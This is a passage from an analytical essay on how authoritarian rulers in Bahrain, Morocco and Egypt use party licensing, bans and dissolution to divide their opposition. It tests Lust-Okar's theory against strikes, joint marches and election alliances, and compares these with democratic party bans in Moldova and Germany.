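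That last accusation is the most relevant to Lust-Okar's theory. By March 2017 al-Wefaq had lost its license and Wa'ad still had one, so the state was accusing a licensed party of supporting an excluded one. Her model requires that licensed parties be punished for such support. But Wa'ad had evidently supported al-Wefaq even though it could see what had happened to that party. The case is therefore better evidence that such threats are real than that they deter licensed parties. Because Wa'ad faced several accusations, it is also impossible to say how much its support for al-Wefaq mattered.

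Designating a group "extremist" or "terrorist" goes further than dissolving it, because taking part in the group can become a crime. A Moscow court designated Alexei Navalny's organizations extremist in 2021. Members of a dissolved society may still meet as private citizens, but members of a designated group risk prosecution for staying in it, and a licensed party that works with them may risk it too. Designation leaves a ruler less room to tolerate a group than any other legal instrument does, although police can still choose whom to pursue.

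A ruler can also dissolve every party, as Mali's military government did by decree in May 2025. In Lust-Okar's terms, such a ban creates an exclusive unified structure.

The table compares the eight instruments, using Bahrain's rules where it has them.

| Instrument | Who decides | What a group can still do if shut out | How it gets back in | Kind of boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Minister, then a court on appeal | Religious, social or professional work | Appeals or applies again | Sharp for elections, loose outside them |
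| Ban on sectarian or regional parties | Minister | The same, or its members join a broader party | Rewrites its program | Sharp on paper, loose if the ruler enforces it selectively |
| Required loyalty | Minister | The same | Accepts the ruler's terms | Sharp for open opponents of the system, vague for others |
| Membership or branch threshold | Registering officials | Recruit, or back another party | Reaches the number | Sharp |
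| Candidate bar | Ministry of Justice | Support other candidates or boycott | Needs a change in the law | Sharp |
| Dissolution | Court, at the minister's request | Nothing in its own name | Appeals, or founds a new party if the minister allows it | Sharp |
| Extremist or terrorist label | Court or cabinet, depending on the country | Almost nothing lawfully | Needs the state to lift the label | Very sharp |
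| Withdrawal of funding | Government or court | Everything, with less money | Waits for the state to restore it | None, only pressure |

### Why a revocable license restrains its holder

A party with a revocable license has to consider that it may lose the license if it joins a protest, a risk it wouldn't face if it had a permanent right to exist.

In the earlier worked example, a licensed party lost 1 by marching alone and 8 by marching with an excluded group. The risk that the ruler would revoke its license could explain the whole difference. Suppose the license is worth 10 to the party over the coming years, and a joint march raises the chance of losing it by 70 percentage points. The party then expects to lose 7 on top of the usual 1. If it had a permanent right to its legal status, it would lose only 1 by marching jointly, as in a unified structure.

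The same example shows how much weaker a ruler's threat becomes if he doesn't keep his side of the bargain. Suppose he is so erratic that the party has a 60 percent chance of losing its license even if it behaves, and an 80 percent chance if it joins the excluded. The joint march now adds only 20 points to the risk, an expected loss of 2, which brings the total loss to 3. At that level, the party protests regardless of who joins it. A ruler who wants to discipline licensed parties therefore has some reason to use written grounds and court procedure, since they help a party predict what would make it lose its license.

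Bahrain's statute offers only part of that predictability, because a society can lose its license for a serious violation of any law, and the minister chooses when to sue. A licensed party is also much easier to watch than a banned one. Under the 2014 amendments, a society must give the minister fifteen days' notice of its general assembly, and he may then ask how many members came, what they decided and how they voted.

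Once a ruler revokes a party's license, he loses this hold over the party. Bahrain extended the penalty from organizations to their former members. Human Rights Watch documented that the 2018 rules also kept these people off the boards of civic associations. A member of one association said that more than 80 percent of its members could not stand for the board because they had belonged to a dissolved group. If an association fails to elect a new board in time, the labor ministry suspends its access to its bank accounts and can appoint board members.

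The interior ministry also controls the "good conduct certificate", which Bahrainis need to take a job, apply to a university or join a sports club. It issues the certificates at its discretion, and Human Rights Watch reports that former prisoners wait months or years for one. The ministry refused one man the certificate he needed to become head of a school, and officials told the school's owner that this was because he had belonged to a political society.

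These two penalties probably restrain people in different ways. The bar on running for office is permanent, so it can frighten members of the societies that still have a license, but people already barred gain nothing by behaving well. Someone without a certificate may still get one later, so even former members of al-Wefaq have a reason to be careful.

### How party bans in democracies differ

Almost all democracies also provide for some kind of ban on parties they see as a threat to democracy, according to the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. On paper, Bahrain's procedure has much of what one would look for in a democratic system, including stated grounds, a court, an appeal and a suspension short of dissolution. It differs in what the grounds are, who the judges are and whether the state must try milder measures first.

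The Venice Commission's *Guidelines on the Prohibition and Dissolution of Political Parties and Analogous Measures* would allow a ban only on parties that use or advocate violence to overthrow the democratic constitutional order, not on those that seek to change the constitution peacefully. Bahrain's rule on "national constants" can exclude a party for seeking peaceful constitutional change, and a party there can also be dissolved for seriously violating an ordinary law.

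*Guidelines on Political Party Regulation*, a joint text by the Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR, Europe's main election-monitoring body, states that an independent court must always decide whether to dissolve a party. Bahrain's king appoints judges and chairs the council that proposes them. A party that loses in a Council of Europe member state can take its case to the European Court of Human Rights, which asks whether the danger to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the leaders' words and acts can fairly be attributed to the party, and whether those words and acts amount to a plan for an undemocratic society. In 2009 that court upheld Spain's ban on Herri Batasuna and Batasuna, two Basque parties linked to the armed group ETA.

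A recent law in Moldova shows how hard the line can be to draw even with these safeguards. Parliament passed it in June 2025, after elections marked by illegal funding and large-scale Russian interference. The law lets the justice ministry seek to dissolve any successor to a party already declared unconstitutional. To identify a successor, a court looks at factors such as shared leaders, ideology, money and structures. Five parties challenged the law that September, and the president of the Constitutional Court asked for outside advice.

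In its *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026), the Venice Commission accepted these criteria as objective, provided that judges weigh them together and treat no single one as proof. It objected to dissolution as the only penalty for a successor party, because a state should ban a party only when nothing milder would work. It also warned that if courts read the criteria too broadly, new parties might refuse to accept former members of banned ones. Lust-Okar described much the same fear among licensed parties in autocracies, so a democratic ban can apparently keep lawful parties away from excluded people too. Moldova's law limits this effect, since most links to a banned party stop counting against a new one after three to five years, whereas Bahrain's bar on members of dissolved societies is permanent, according to Human Rights Watch.

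Germany is debating whether to ban Alternative for Germany (AfD), which won 43 percent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt's state election in September 2026. The International Bar Association's *Germany reckons with constitutional power to ban parties following AfD election victory* reports that over 1,000 lawyers and legal scholars have urged the federal parliament and government to request a ban. Supporters think the party's growth makes a ban more urgent, while opponents think it makes one harder to justify.

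The politicians who would request a ban on the AfD compete with it for votes, so they have an interest in the result, as a king's minister does when he sues an opposition society. But the Federal Constitutional Court would make the decision, and it has refused such a request before. In 2017 it found the aims of the party now called Die Heimat unconstitutional, but declined to ban the party because it was too weak to achieve them.

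## Did Morocco's legal opposition stay away from the excluded?

Morocco's licensed parties generally kept away from excluded groups when a protest might threaten the king, as Lust-Okar's argument predicts. But they marched with those groups several times when the target was a foreign power or an elected government. The Moroccan evidence is less clear on the argument's prediction about when licensed parties should fall quiet.

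### How Hassan II built a divided structure

At independence in 1956 the monarchy's main rival was Istiqlal, the nationalist party that had led the struggle against French rule. Its left wing broke away in 1959 to form a socialist party. According to Mekouar, the palace encouraged such splits and sponsored rival parties led by rural notables. The socialists opposed the monarchy outright, and the state used force against them. It carried out the mass arrests of 1963, and Mekouar attributes the 1965 killing of Mehdi Ben Barka, the best-known Moroccan socialist, to the secret services. In 1972 and 1974 the state detained and tortured hundreds of members of Ila al-Amam ("Forward"), a Marxist-Leninist group.

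The king had repressed the left, but he still wasn't safe, and army officers tried to overthrow him in 1971 and 1972. The left could support him on Morocco's claim to Western Sahara, a Spanish colony, without giving up its economic program. According to Mekouar, the communist leader Ali Yata wrote his letter of support in 1969, and his party was legalized six years later. Most of the socialists regrouped as the Socialist Union of Popular Forces (USFP) and accepted similar terms.

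The Marxist-Leninists refused those terms. In 1977 a court sentenced Abraham Serfaty, an engineer in Ila al-Amam, to life in prison for founding illegal organizations and plotting to overthrow the monarchy. According to Human Rights Watch's *Morocco and Western Sahara*, the king told a French interviewer in July 1991 that Serfaty would get no pardon until he recognized the Sahara as Moroccan. The same declaration had helped Yata's party get a license. Two months after the interview the king relented, and the government expelled Serfaty to France on the day of his release.

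Justice and Charity stayed outside for a different reason. Its leader, Abdessalam Yassine, challenged the king's religious standing. In 1974 he wrote an open letter telling Hassan II to repent. The king had him confined to a psychiatric hospital for three years and later placed under house arrest. Human Rights Watch reported that the state was still prosecuting the movement's members in 1990, although Yassine preached nonviolence.

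### The crises of 1981 and 1984

In Lust-Okar's model, licensed parties protest early in a crisis, while the excluded are weak, and withdraw as the excluded grow stronger. The first half of this prediction fits the events of June 1981, when the Democratic Confederation of Labor (CDT), which was close to the USFP, called a general strike against higher food prices, and riots followed in Casablanca.

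The riots of January 1984 fit the model less well. They began among school students, and the licensed parties had not called for protest even though the excluded opposition was still weak. MERIP's *Winter of Discontent* (1984) found evidence of Islamist agitation in the unrest, but Morocco's Islamists were divided into as many as 20 groups. Such a fragmented movement could hardly have taken over a party's march, so under the model the licensed parties had little reason to hold back. They may have done so because they remembered the arrests of union leaders after the 1981 strike, or because they hoped for government posts. Mekouar writes that Istiqlal's place in government after the unrest of the early 1980s completed its absorption into the regime.

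### The general strike of December 1990

The next crisis is a better test because we have a fuller account of who called the protest and what they did afterwards. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies kept at Swarthmore College, two union confederations announced on November 27, 1990 that they would hold a one-day general strike on December 14. They were the CDT and the General Union of Moroccan Workers, which was tied to Istiqlal. They wanted the government to double the minimum wage from $130 to $260 a month. The government called the strike illegal, then met the unions and promised unspecified raises, but the unions went ahead with the strike.

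Between 40 and 80 percent of workers stayed away from work, though the government and the unions disputed the figure. In Fez, 20,000 people filled the streets, and some of the younger ones began to burn hotels, banks and shops. Soldiers used tear gas, batons and in some cases live ammunition. The government admitted to two deaths, while hospital officials confirmed about 33. The union organizers distanced themselves from the arson and looting.

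On December 17 the unions declared the strike a success and threatened another if they did not get their raise. Opposition parties asked for an independent inquiry into the violence. Within weeks the government announced a 15 percent raise for all workers and a higher minimum wage. This was less than the unions had demanded, but they did not call a second strike over pay.

That is roughly the behavior Lust-Okar describes, since the unions stopped while part of their demand was still unmet. But they had also won a raise, so satisfaction as well as fear could explain their restraint. The angry youths, workers and students who turned the strike into a riot don't seem to have belonged to any one excluded organization. If the unions were afraid of losing control of another strike, the danger came from an unorganized crowd at least as much as from Justice and Charity.

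The punishments differed as the model requires. Human Rights Watch reports that by March 1991 courts had sentenced some 850 people to up to fifteen years in prison over the December riots. The authorities also charged the editor of Istiqlal's newspaper with spreading false information about the number of casualties, but within days his trial was on hold indefinitely. His case shows that a licensed party could publicly dispute the government's version of a massacre and face fairly mild consequences, though the offenses were too different for the comparison to prove that a license protected him.

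The strike's timing fits the theory less well. It came seven years into the austerity program that Morocco had adopted under pressure from its lenders, when licensed groups should already have gone quiet. The Nonviolent Action Database attributes the delay to the war in Western Sahara, which kept most Moroccans supporting the king until his army gained the advantage. In Lust-Okar's model, the strength of the excluded matters, not the number of years since a crisis began, so a strike this late could still fit. But testing that requires a measure of their strength that doesn't depend on what the licensed parties did. Without one, any protest by a licensed party could count as "early".

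### The Gulf War marches

A month after the strike, the American-led war against Iraq gave the opposition a more popular cause. Hassan II had sent about 1,300 soldiers to join the coalition forces in Saudi Arabia, and the strength of public anger seems to have surprised him. In an interview on January 15, 1991, he claimed to have arranged for each party to demonstrate in a different city, which would have kept even the licensed parties apart. He warned that he would declare a state of siege at the slightest disorder.

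The legal opposition did not stay away from the excluded for long. The king allowed a general strike in solidarity with Iraq that opposition parties and unions had called for January 28, then authorized five opposition parties to march together in Rabat on February 3. About 300,000 people took part. Human Rights Watch cites an Agence France-Presse report that they included more than 10,000 highly disciplined supporters of the illegal Islamist movement.

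The king had authorized the February march, which removed much of the penalty for taking part, so this huge joint mobilization does not contradict Lust-Okar as it first seems to. In the earlier worked example, a licensed party will march with anyone if the penalty for joint protest is small. The march therefore shows that the parties could tolerate the Islamists, but not whether they would have defied the king to march with them.

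A better test is what the parties did after they saw how many followers the Islamists could bring. Some of them planned another march with the unions, in Casablanca on February 24, but the Interior Ministry banned it as a threat to public order. Amnesty International's *Morocco* (1991) records that the government banned most demonstrations after February 3, and that police broke up many with truncheons and sometimes tear gas. So three weeks after the Rabat march, some licensed groups were still willing to risk Islamists joining them, and the state stopped them. They may have known that a ban was likely and applied mainly to please their members. Even so, this counts against the idea that seeing a strong excluded group was enough to make the licensed parties stop protesting.

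Later protests show more clearly what the king would tolerate. In October 2000 the prime minister joined an enormous pro-Palestinian march in Rabat, according to Al Bawaba's *700,000 Moroccan Demonstrators Protest Mideast Violence* (2000). Reuters reported that, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, members of the licensed Islamist party marched beside militants of Justice and Charity in a crowd of up to 50,000. In October 2014 Justice and Charity's trade unionists joined unions and non-Islamist parties in a one-day general strike. Masbah notes that even unions and parties loyal to the palace supported the strike, arguing that it targeted the elected government and not the regime.

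Licensed groups could apparently protest alongside excluded ones with little risk as long as they did not oppose the king. When some parties urged him to bring the troops home from Saudi Arabia in 1991, he warned that criticizing the army's mission was a crime. Lust-Okar assumes that a licensed party risks more by protesting with excluded groups than by protesting alone. In Morocco, the added risk seems to have depended on the target of the protest as well as on who took part.

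### From the street to the constitution

After 1991 the licensed opposition put most of its effort into bargaining over the constitution. In 1992 Istiqlal, the USFP and several smaller parties formed an alliance called the Koutla ("bloc") and sent the king proposals for reform. He put his own text to a referendum that September, and the two main parties refused to take part. After the 1993 elections he offered them ministries, but the talks broke down because he insisted on keeping Driss Basri, his powerful interior minister.

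The 1996 constitution gave the opposition a lower house elected entirely by direct vote. It also created an indirectly elected upper house with the power to bring down a government, which limited what the opposition could gain from winning the lower one. This time Istiqlal and the USFP supported the king's text. The USFP won the most seats in the 1997 election. In February 1998 Hassan II asked its leader, Abderrahmane Youssoufi, who had spent years in exile, to form a government, in which Basri kept the interior ministry. Moroccans call this change of government the *alternance*, or alternation in power.

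Outsiders cannot easily join in pressure through proposals, boycotts and refusals of office, so the model predicts that parties that had become wary of street protest would use these methods. But parties also tend to negotiate when a ruler shows that he is willing to, so the change of method doesn't prove that they feared the Islamists. Middle East Policy Council's *King Hassan's Strategy of Political Dualism* describes the king combining steps towards pluralism with an older role as arbiter, deciding matters the parties were too divided to settle themselves. The constitutional talks suited that role because the parties had to bring their demands to him.

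In the same years the state let some of the Islamists into legal politics. Their leaders had once belonged to Islamic Youth (Chabiba Islamiyya), a radical group that Mekouar says the authorities had used against the left in the universities. They left it in the early 1980s and accepted the king's authority. In the 1990s they merged with a small party headed by Abdelkrim al-Khatib, who had close ties to the palace and required them to recognize the king's supremacy as a condition of the merger. The combined party took the name Party of Justice and Development (PJD) in 1998.

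### Mekouar's cycle of loyal oppositions

Mekouar explains this sequence by distinguishing vocal loyalists, who are still negotiating their admission, from non-vocal loyalists, whom the palace has already co-opted. Disloyal groups have no hope of admission unless they recognize the king's supremacy.

In his account, the palace absorbs each vocal group in turn and helps another take over its role. Istiqlal was the first such group. The USFP then became the main vocal party until it entered government in 1998, when the PJD replaced it.

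The amendment helps explain why the king kept admitting new parties. A party that has spent years in government struggles to speak for people angry with the government. If no other licensed party speaks for them, they may turn to Justice and Charity. The king therefore benefits from at least one licensed critic that the public still believes.

But the cycle is less regular than Mekouar suggests. He treats Istiqlal as a faithful supporter of the monarchy from the mid-1980s, yet its union helped call the general strike of 1990, so an absorbed party could evidently cause trouble again. The newest party in Mekouar's scheme is the Authenticity and Modernity Party (PAM). Fouad Ali El Himma, a friend of the king and a former senior interior ministry official, founded it in 2008, so it was never an opponent that the king had to win over. It won the most seats in local elections the next year.

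Mekouar also predicted in 2010 that Justice and Charity would be the next to enter legal politics, and that Yassine's death would make this easier. Yassine died in December 2012, but the movement is still excluded. Alyaoum24's *«العدل والإحسان» تعلن مقاطعة انتخابات 23 شتنبر وتدعو إلى عدم المشاركة* (2026) reports that on September 9, 2026 the movement urged Moroccans to boycott that month's parliamentary election. It argued that Morocco's elected institutions have no real power and that the authorities ban, arrest and prosecute opponents. The movement was able to publish this statement during the campaign, which suggests that the state still tolerates it.

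### What office did to the socialists and the PJD

Both parties lost much of their following by governing. The USFP fell from 57 seats in 1997 to 38 in 2007. Turnout dropped from 51.6 percent in 2002 to 37 percent in 2007, according to figures Mekouar cites. The drop in turnout reflects on the whole party system and not just the socialists, but voters plainly had not got what they hoped for from the *alternance*.

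The PJD was cautious long before it governed. After suicide bombings in Casablanca in May 2003, it accepted a strict anti-terrorism law. Research that Mekouar cites attributes this partly to its wish to lower the risk that the state would exclude it again. This is some of the most direct evidence from Morocco that fear of losing a license changes a party's behavior. Ahmed Raissouni, who led the religious movement allied with the party, had to resign the same year after suggesting that someone other than the king could be commander of the faithful.

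In 2011 the PJD stayed out of the February 20 Movement's protests, which Justice and Charity joined. The PJD then led the government for ten years and had to answer for decisions that were the king's to make. Its second prime minister, Saad Eddine El Othmani, signed the 2020 declaration that restored ties with Israel, which the party had long opposed. In 2021 the party fell from 125 seats to 13.

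Alyaoum24 reported that the PJD's leader, Abdelilah Benkirane, told a rally in September 2026 that the El Othmani government had almost finished off the party. He also appealed there to Justice and Charity to take part in the election, arguing that a boycott would help the enemies of reform. A licensed party can therefore speak openly to an excluded one, at least when asking it to vote.

The PJD has recovered since leaving office, winning 54 seats in the September election, according to ABC News' *Morocco’s Authenticity and Modernity Party wins parliamentary election* (2026). Three days after the vote, its national council unanimously decided to stay in opposition, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Après les législatives, le PJD choisit de rester dans l’opposition* (2026). The PJD seems to have moved from non-vocal back to vocal, the reverse of Mekouar's cycle. Its voters deserted it when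 it governed, so it now has a reason to remain a critic that is unrelated to fear of punishment.

### Protesters who belong to no party

In September 2025 eight women died after cesarean sections in Agadir, and young Moroccans began to protest under the name GenZ 212, after the country's dialing code. The Washington Institute's *Morocco’s Election Highlights Lingering Protest Grievances* lists their complaints as poor hospitals and schools, corruption and youth unemployment. The protesters organized on Discord, Instagram and TikTok, without leaders or help from a party. Some called for the prime minister to resign, but the movement mainly demanded better services. It was therefore moderate in Lust-Okar's terms, although it stood outside formal politics like an excluded group.

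Licensing gives the king no direct hold on people like these, who have no license to revoke and no offices to close. He can't easily bargain with them either, because nobody can promise that the others will go home. The state fell back on arrests and prosecutions. allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report, cites official figures showing that more than 600 people were still in prison a year later. The streets were quiet, the movement's Discord server was nearly inactive, and the remaining activists were focused on the prisoners. Mehdi Alioua, a sociologist in Rabat, told the broadcaster that the trials and prison terms naturally deterred people.

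The licensing system may still have weakened the movement indirectly, by discouraging parties from helping it. Alioua noted that neither the parties nor the established unions had followed up the protests. A party that adopted the movement would have taken responsibility for a crowd it could not control, as the unions had in Fez in 1990. But simpler explanations are that three of the largest parties were in the government the protesters wanted to bring down, and that the protesters distrusted parties and kept their distance from them. Only the conduct of the opposition parties, chiefly the PJD, could show whether fear of the palace mattered, and Alioua did not distinguish them from the other parties in that remark.

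Before the election of September 23, 2026, the parties tried to win the protesters over with promises of jobs and affordable housing (Eljechtimi and Dziadosz, 2026, *Morocco's political parties battle youth disenchantment ahead of election*). Turnout was 38 percent, the lowest since 2007. The three parties of the outgoing government still took the first three places. PAM won 97 of the 395 seats, the National Rally of Independents 66 and Istiqlal 65 (El Jechtimi, 2026, *PAM party wins most seats in Morocco's parliamentary election*).

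The low turnout doesn't measure support for the protesters or for Justice and Charity's boycott. In CIVICUS's *Morocco* (2026), Zakaria El Hamel, who runs a youth organization, says some young people stayed away deliberately while others faced practical obstacles or had little interest. According to reports before the vote, people aged 18 to 24 made up only about 4 percent of registered voters.

That last figure suggests a limit on what the king can achieve through party law. A bargain with a licensed party restrains its leaders and the members who listen to them. When few young people join parties or register to vote, the bargain restrains few of the people most likely to protest, and the state has to deter the rest one by one. *Morocco's Generation of Disillusionment* (allAfrica, 2026) described the country as calmer in November 2026. Two months earlier, Alioua had warned that people were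 still angry and that it would take little to restart the protests.

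## What did Egypt's rulers gain by licensing parties and banning the Muslim Brotherhood?

Egypt's rulers gained a licensed opposition that rarely protested and never came close to winning an election. They failed to stop it from allying with the Muslim Brotherhood, which twice ran for parliament on licensed parties' lists. Lust-Okar codes Egypt as unified under Nasser and Sadat and divided under Mubarak, and it is the only country in the study whose coding changes.

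### How Sadat created a licensed opposition

Egypt's first legal opposition parties began as parts of the state's own organization, the Arab Socialist Union, which was the only lawful political organization when Sadat succeeded Nasser in 1970. *Division Leads to Protests* (Ueno, 2024) describes how Sadat split it in 1976 into three "platforms" of the right, center and left and had them compete in an election. The right became the Liberal Party, the left became Tagammu ("Rally"), and the center became the ruling party, known from 1978 as the National Democratic Party (NDP).

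Sadat's turn towards the market had set leftists and admirers of Nasser against him. According to Country Studies, a handbook series from the US Library of Congress, he balanced them by letting two older movements back into politics: the Wafd, the liberal party that had led the independence movement, and the mainstream Islamic movement. He freed jailed members of the Brotherhood. MERIP (1987) reports that he also encouraged the Socialist Labor Party to form in 1978 as a "loyal opposition" that would compete with the Wafd and Tagammu. All three parties received licenses, but the Brotherhood did not.

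### The Political Parties Committee

Law 40 of 1977 required every new party to get approval from a Political Parties Committee. The committee had seven members: the head of the upper house, who chaired it, the ministers of justice, the interior and parliamentary affairs, and three former judges. By Human Rights Watch's count, the president appointed six of them. A party's program had to differ significantly from those of existing parties, and the party could not be based on class, sect or region or discriminate by religion. The state relied on that last rule to keep the Brotherhood out.

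From 1977 to the end of 2004, the committee rejected 63 applications and approved two, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Political Parties Law in Practice*. The count seems to leave out the liberal Ghad ("Tomorrow") party, which the committee licensed in late 2004.

The rules gave the committee wide discretion, as the Nasserist politician Hamdeen Sabahi discovered when he tried to register a party called Karama ("Dignity"). The committee first rejected it because its program was too similar to those of existing parties. In October 2004 it rejected Karama again, this time for a "radical ideology". Sabahi concluded that "the ruling party has the right to select its opposition".

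Wasat ("Center") had a harder time getting a license. Abu al-Ila Madi and other members of the Brotherhood, frustrated by the limits of working illegally, applied for one in 1996 without their leaders' permission. The Brotherhood pressed some signatories to withdraw, which left the application with too few signatures. Two days after the committee rejected it, security officers arrested Madi and two colleagues. A military court later acquitted them. In 2005 a panel of judges recommended that the Supreme Administrative Court license the party, but seven of its Coptic Christian founders then withdrew their signatures. Madi said that a security agency had pressured them. By 2009 the authorities had refused Wasat four times, as Al-Bab's *Selecting opposition* (2009) noted.

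Mubarak did not choose all of his licensed opponents, unlike the ruler in Lust-Okar's model. A rejected party could appeal to the administrative courts, and most of the opposition parties founded before 2000 got their licenses that way. But the licensing committee could suspend a licensed party, and Al-Bab reports that seven of Egypt's 17 licensed parties were frozen. A 2005 reform let new parties notify the committee instead of asking permission. Human Rights Watch's *The 2005 Amendments to the Law* found that the committee could still object on vague grounds such as "national unity", and that the president still appointed eight of its nine members.

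### What a license was worth

Only a licensed party could lawfully engage in politics, and under the electoral system of the 1980s, candidates for parliament had to belong to one. A licensed party could also publish a newspaper without the permit that other publishers needed, which mattered because television rarely mentioned the opposition. The Wafd's paper had a circulation of more than 125,000 by 1987, according to MERIP. Mubarak invited only licensed parties to his "national dialogue" meetings. In 2005, when Egypt first let several candidates run for president, each licensed party could nominate a candidate without meeting the strict conditions that others faced.

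A licensed party still depended on the ruler. Mubarak kept a state of emergency throughout his presidency, so even licensed parties could not freely hold rallies. A party could also easily lose its legal status. Sadat outlawed the Labor Party in 1981, and the state recognized it again in 1982, after it had supported Mubarak for president.

Ueno argues that the benefits went mainly to party leaders and their friends. Tagammu's founder led the party from 1976 to 2003, and the Wafd's founder led his from 1978 until his death in 2000. Leaders like these controlled their parties' candidate lists and newspapers, and they suspended younger members who challenged them. Mubarak may therefore have needed to satisfy only a few people to restrain a whole party.

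### Was Sadat's Egypt really unified?

In January 1977, before parliament passed Law 40, the government cut subsidies on basic foods, and riots spread across the country until it restored the subsidies. The riots show how dangerous an economic crisis could be for Sadat, but they are weak evidence for a theory about opposition leaders because angry crowds, rather than a party, started them.

The Labor Party's behavior is more informative. In the 1979 election Sadat repressed Tagammu and the Wafd and let only Labor compete with the NDP, which won all but thirty seats, according to Country Studies. Yet Labor soon turned against him over his separate peace with Israel, corruption and his economic policy. In September 1981 he arrested almost all of its leaders, along with Islamists, leftists and Wafdists. A party that Sadat had sponsored thus grew bolder as his position worsened, as Lust-Okar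 expects of moderates in a unified structure. An article in Iran Daily, a newspaper and not a scholarly source, argues instead that neither legal nor banned groups ever put real pressure on Nasser, Sadat or Mubarak.

On paper, however, Sadat's Egypt had a divided structure from 1977, with several licensed parties and an unlicensed Brotherhood. Ueno, who uses Lust-Okar's categories, traces that structure to Sadat's reform of 1976. Lust-Okar herself classifies Sadat's Egypt as unified, which makes sense only if practice counts as well as law. She allows for this by counting selective enforcement as part of the structure. In practice, Sadat let the Brotherhood organize and publish for most of the 1970s, and in 1981 he arrested opponents of every kind. The first policy was close to including everyone and the second to excluding everyone, and her unified category covers both.

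The difficulty is that Mubarak treated the Brotherhood in much the same way in his first decade.

| Period | Legal opposition | Treatment of the Brotherhood | Lust-Okar's coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasser | None | Banned and jailed | Unified |
| Sadat, 1976–1981 | Some parties | Unlicensed but tolerated until the arrests of 1981 | Unified |
| Mubarak, 1980s | Some parties | Unlicensed but tolerated, and in parliament | Divided |
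| Mubarak, 1990s | Some parties | Unlicensed and heavily repressed | Divided |

If we code the structure by law, Sadat's last years belong with Mubarak's, and the theory loses much of its evidence from unified structures. Coding by practice instead puts Mubarak's first decade with Sadat's years. The coding is therefore not very persuasive after 1976. Judging by practice is reasonable in a country where officials enforced laws selectively, but it risks circular reasoning, because a scholar who already knows when the opposition went quiet may be tempted to date the division from then.

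### The alliances of 1984 and 1987

In 1984 Egyptians voted for party lists, and a list needed 8 percent of the vote to win any seats. The Brotherhood, which had supporters but could not enter a list, ran with the Wafd, a licensed party that had only recently returned to politics. Country Studies reports that the alliance won 58 of 448 seats with 15 percent of the vote, while the threshold kept the smaller parties out of parliament.

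Three years later the Wafd ran alone, and the Brotherhood joined the Labor and Liberal parties in the Islamic Alliance, under the slogan "Islam is the solution". Country Studies explains that Labor and the Liberals wanted to make up for their limited popular appeal. Neither had much organization outside Cairo. The list officially belonged to Labor because the Brotherhood could not legally take part. The alliance won 60 seats and the Wafd won 35.

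The Brotherhood gained seats and a platform from these alliances, and its partners gained votes they could not have won alone. The Labor Party was also changing, and by 1987 the editor of its newspaper was a former Marxist who had become an Islamist.

Mubarak allowed both alliances and lost little by doing so. The NDP still took 390 seats in 1984, and he could point to a parliament with a genuine opposition in it. Because he tolerated the alliances, the licensed parties had little reason to fear the punishment that Lust-Okar's model depends on. The alliances therefore narrow the model without refuting it, since legal status alone did not stop the licensed parties and the Brotherhood from cooperating when the ruler allowed it.

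The incentive to cooperate weakened in 1990, after the Supreme Constitutional Court struck down the list system because it discriminated against independents. Members of the Brotherhood could now run as individuals, without a licensed party. This change in electoral law thus explains some of the decline in cooperation that Lust-Okar attributes to the fear of punishment, and it came from a court, not from a ruler trying to divide his opponents.

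### Why the licensed parties were quiet in the 1990s

The licensed parties hardly protested against the austerity program that began in 1991. According to openDemocracy's *Return of tamed opposition in Egypt*, Lust-Okar noted that secular parties did not contest the regime's economic policies or use its weakness to mobilize mass protest. Ueno finds that peaceful political protests in the 1990s were mostly one-off events about the Palestinians. As in Morocco, protesting against a foreign opponent was safer than protesting against the ruler.

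This period fits her theory best, but the parties may also have been too weak to do more. They held only a handful of the 444 elected seats, had little access to the unions and professional associations, and had driven out many of their most active members. The argument that parties could have mobilized people but chose not to is weaker for Egypt than for Morocco.

The Brotherhood's behavior also complicates the explanation. It too was reluctant to protest in the 1990s, so it was unlikely to join a licensed party's march. On Lust-Okar's model, the licensed parties should therefore have felt freer to hold one. They may have overestimated the risk, since leftists suspected that the Brotherhood, with its far larger following, would take over any joint action. But that fear came from the Brotherhood's strength, and licensing the group would not have removed it.

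Until about 1997, the government was also fighting armed Islamists, chiefly al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya, and it repressed the Brotherhood more harshly as the armed groups' violence increased. This repression made any contact with Islamists more dangerous. It also makes the effect of the ban hard to separate from that of arrests and military trials, which the political scientist Elizabeth Nugent considers the more important cause of division.

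### Eighty-eight seats and the answer to them

The ban did not keep the Brotherhood small. Only one of its 170 candidates won in the 1995 election. In 2005 its candidates, running as independents, won 88 seats, about a fifth of the parliament, while the licensed opposition won very few. The Brotherhood had built its following partly through social services, especially among the urban middle class.

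After the Brotherhood did well in the first stage of voting, monitors reported state-sponsored violence and massive irregularities in the later stages, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2007 the government amended the constitution to prohibit parties based on religion, which until then only ordinary law had prohibited. Ueno notes that the 2007 amendments also made it easier for licensed parties to run a candidate for president, by lowering the required share of seats from 5 to 3 percent and, for ten years, exempting any party that had won a seat. Mubarak therefore made a license more valuable while making it harder for the Brotherhood to get one.

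The next parliamentary election, in 2010, showed how little that license could gain a party. MERIP's *The Liquidation of Egypt’s Illiberal Experiment* (2010) describes how the government took election management away from judges, whose supervision in 2000 and 2005 had made the results more credible. The NDP won 424 of 508 seats. The Wafd and the Brotherhood withdrew before the second round. Tagammu's leader stayed in, and some of his own members tried to storm the party's headquarters. Moussa (2026), in *Egypt’s Divided Political Society and ‘Loyal Opposition’*, attributes the parties' choices to their separate interests rather than any agreement. Still, the licensed Wafd took the same step as the banned Brotherhood, at a time when the ruler had left the party almost nothing to lose.

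Before then, toleration had also restrained the Brotherhood. *Survival and Containment Strategies of Arab Regimes* (Sha’ban, 2009) argues that Egypt's Islamists deliberately limited their success in elections to avoid repression. A tolerated group can still lose its seats, its charities and its leaders' freedom. In Lust-Okar's model, excluded groups have much less to lose, which may be why the model does not predict how cautious the Brotherhood was.

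### Protesters from the parties that Mubarak refused

By rejecting new parties, Mubarak also left experienced politicians with no legal outlet. Ueno argues that this is why protest grew in the 2000s even though the rules had barely changed. Licensed parties expelled members who wanted more say, and the Brotherhood forced out members who wanted a license. The state refused to license the splinter groups they formed, which gave both kinds of group a reason to protest. These groups could also cooperate more easily than the larger organizations because neither kind was strong enough to dominate the other.

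Ueno's main example is Kifaya ("Enough"), a movement against Mubarak's long presidency and his son's possible succession. Its six founders included Madi, an Islamist from Wasat, and Amin Iskandar, a Nasserist from Karama. The committee rejected both parties in October 2004, and Kifaya held its first protest that December.

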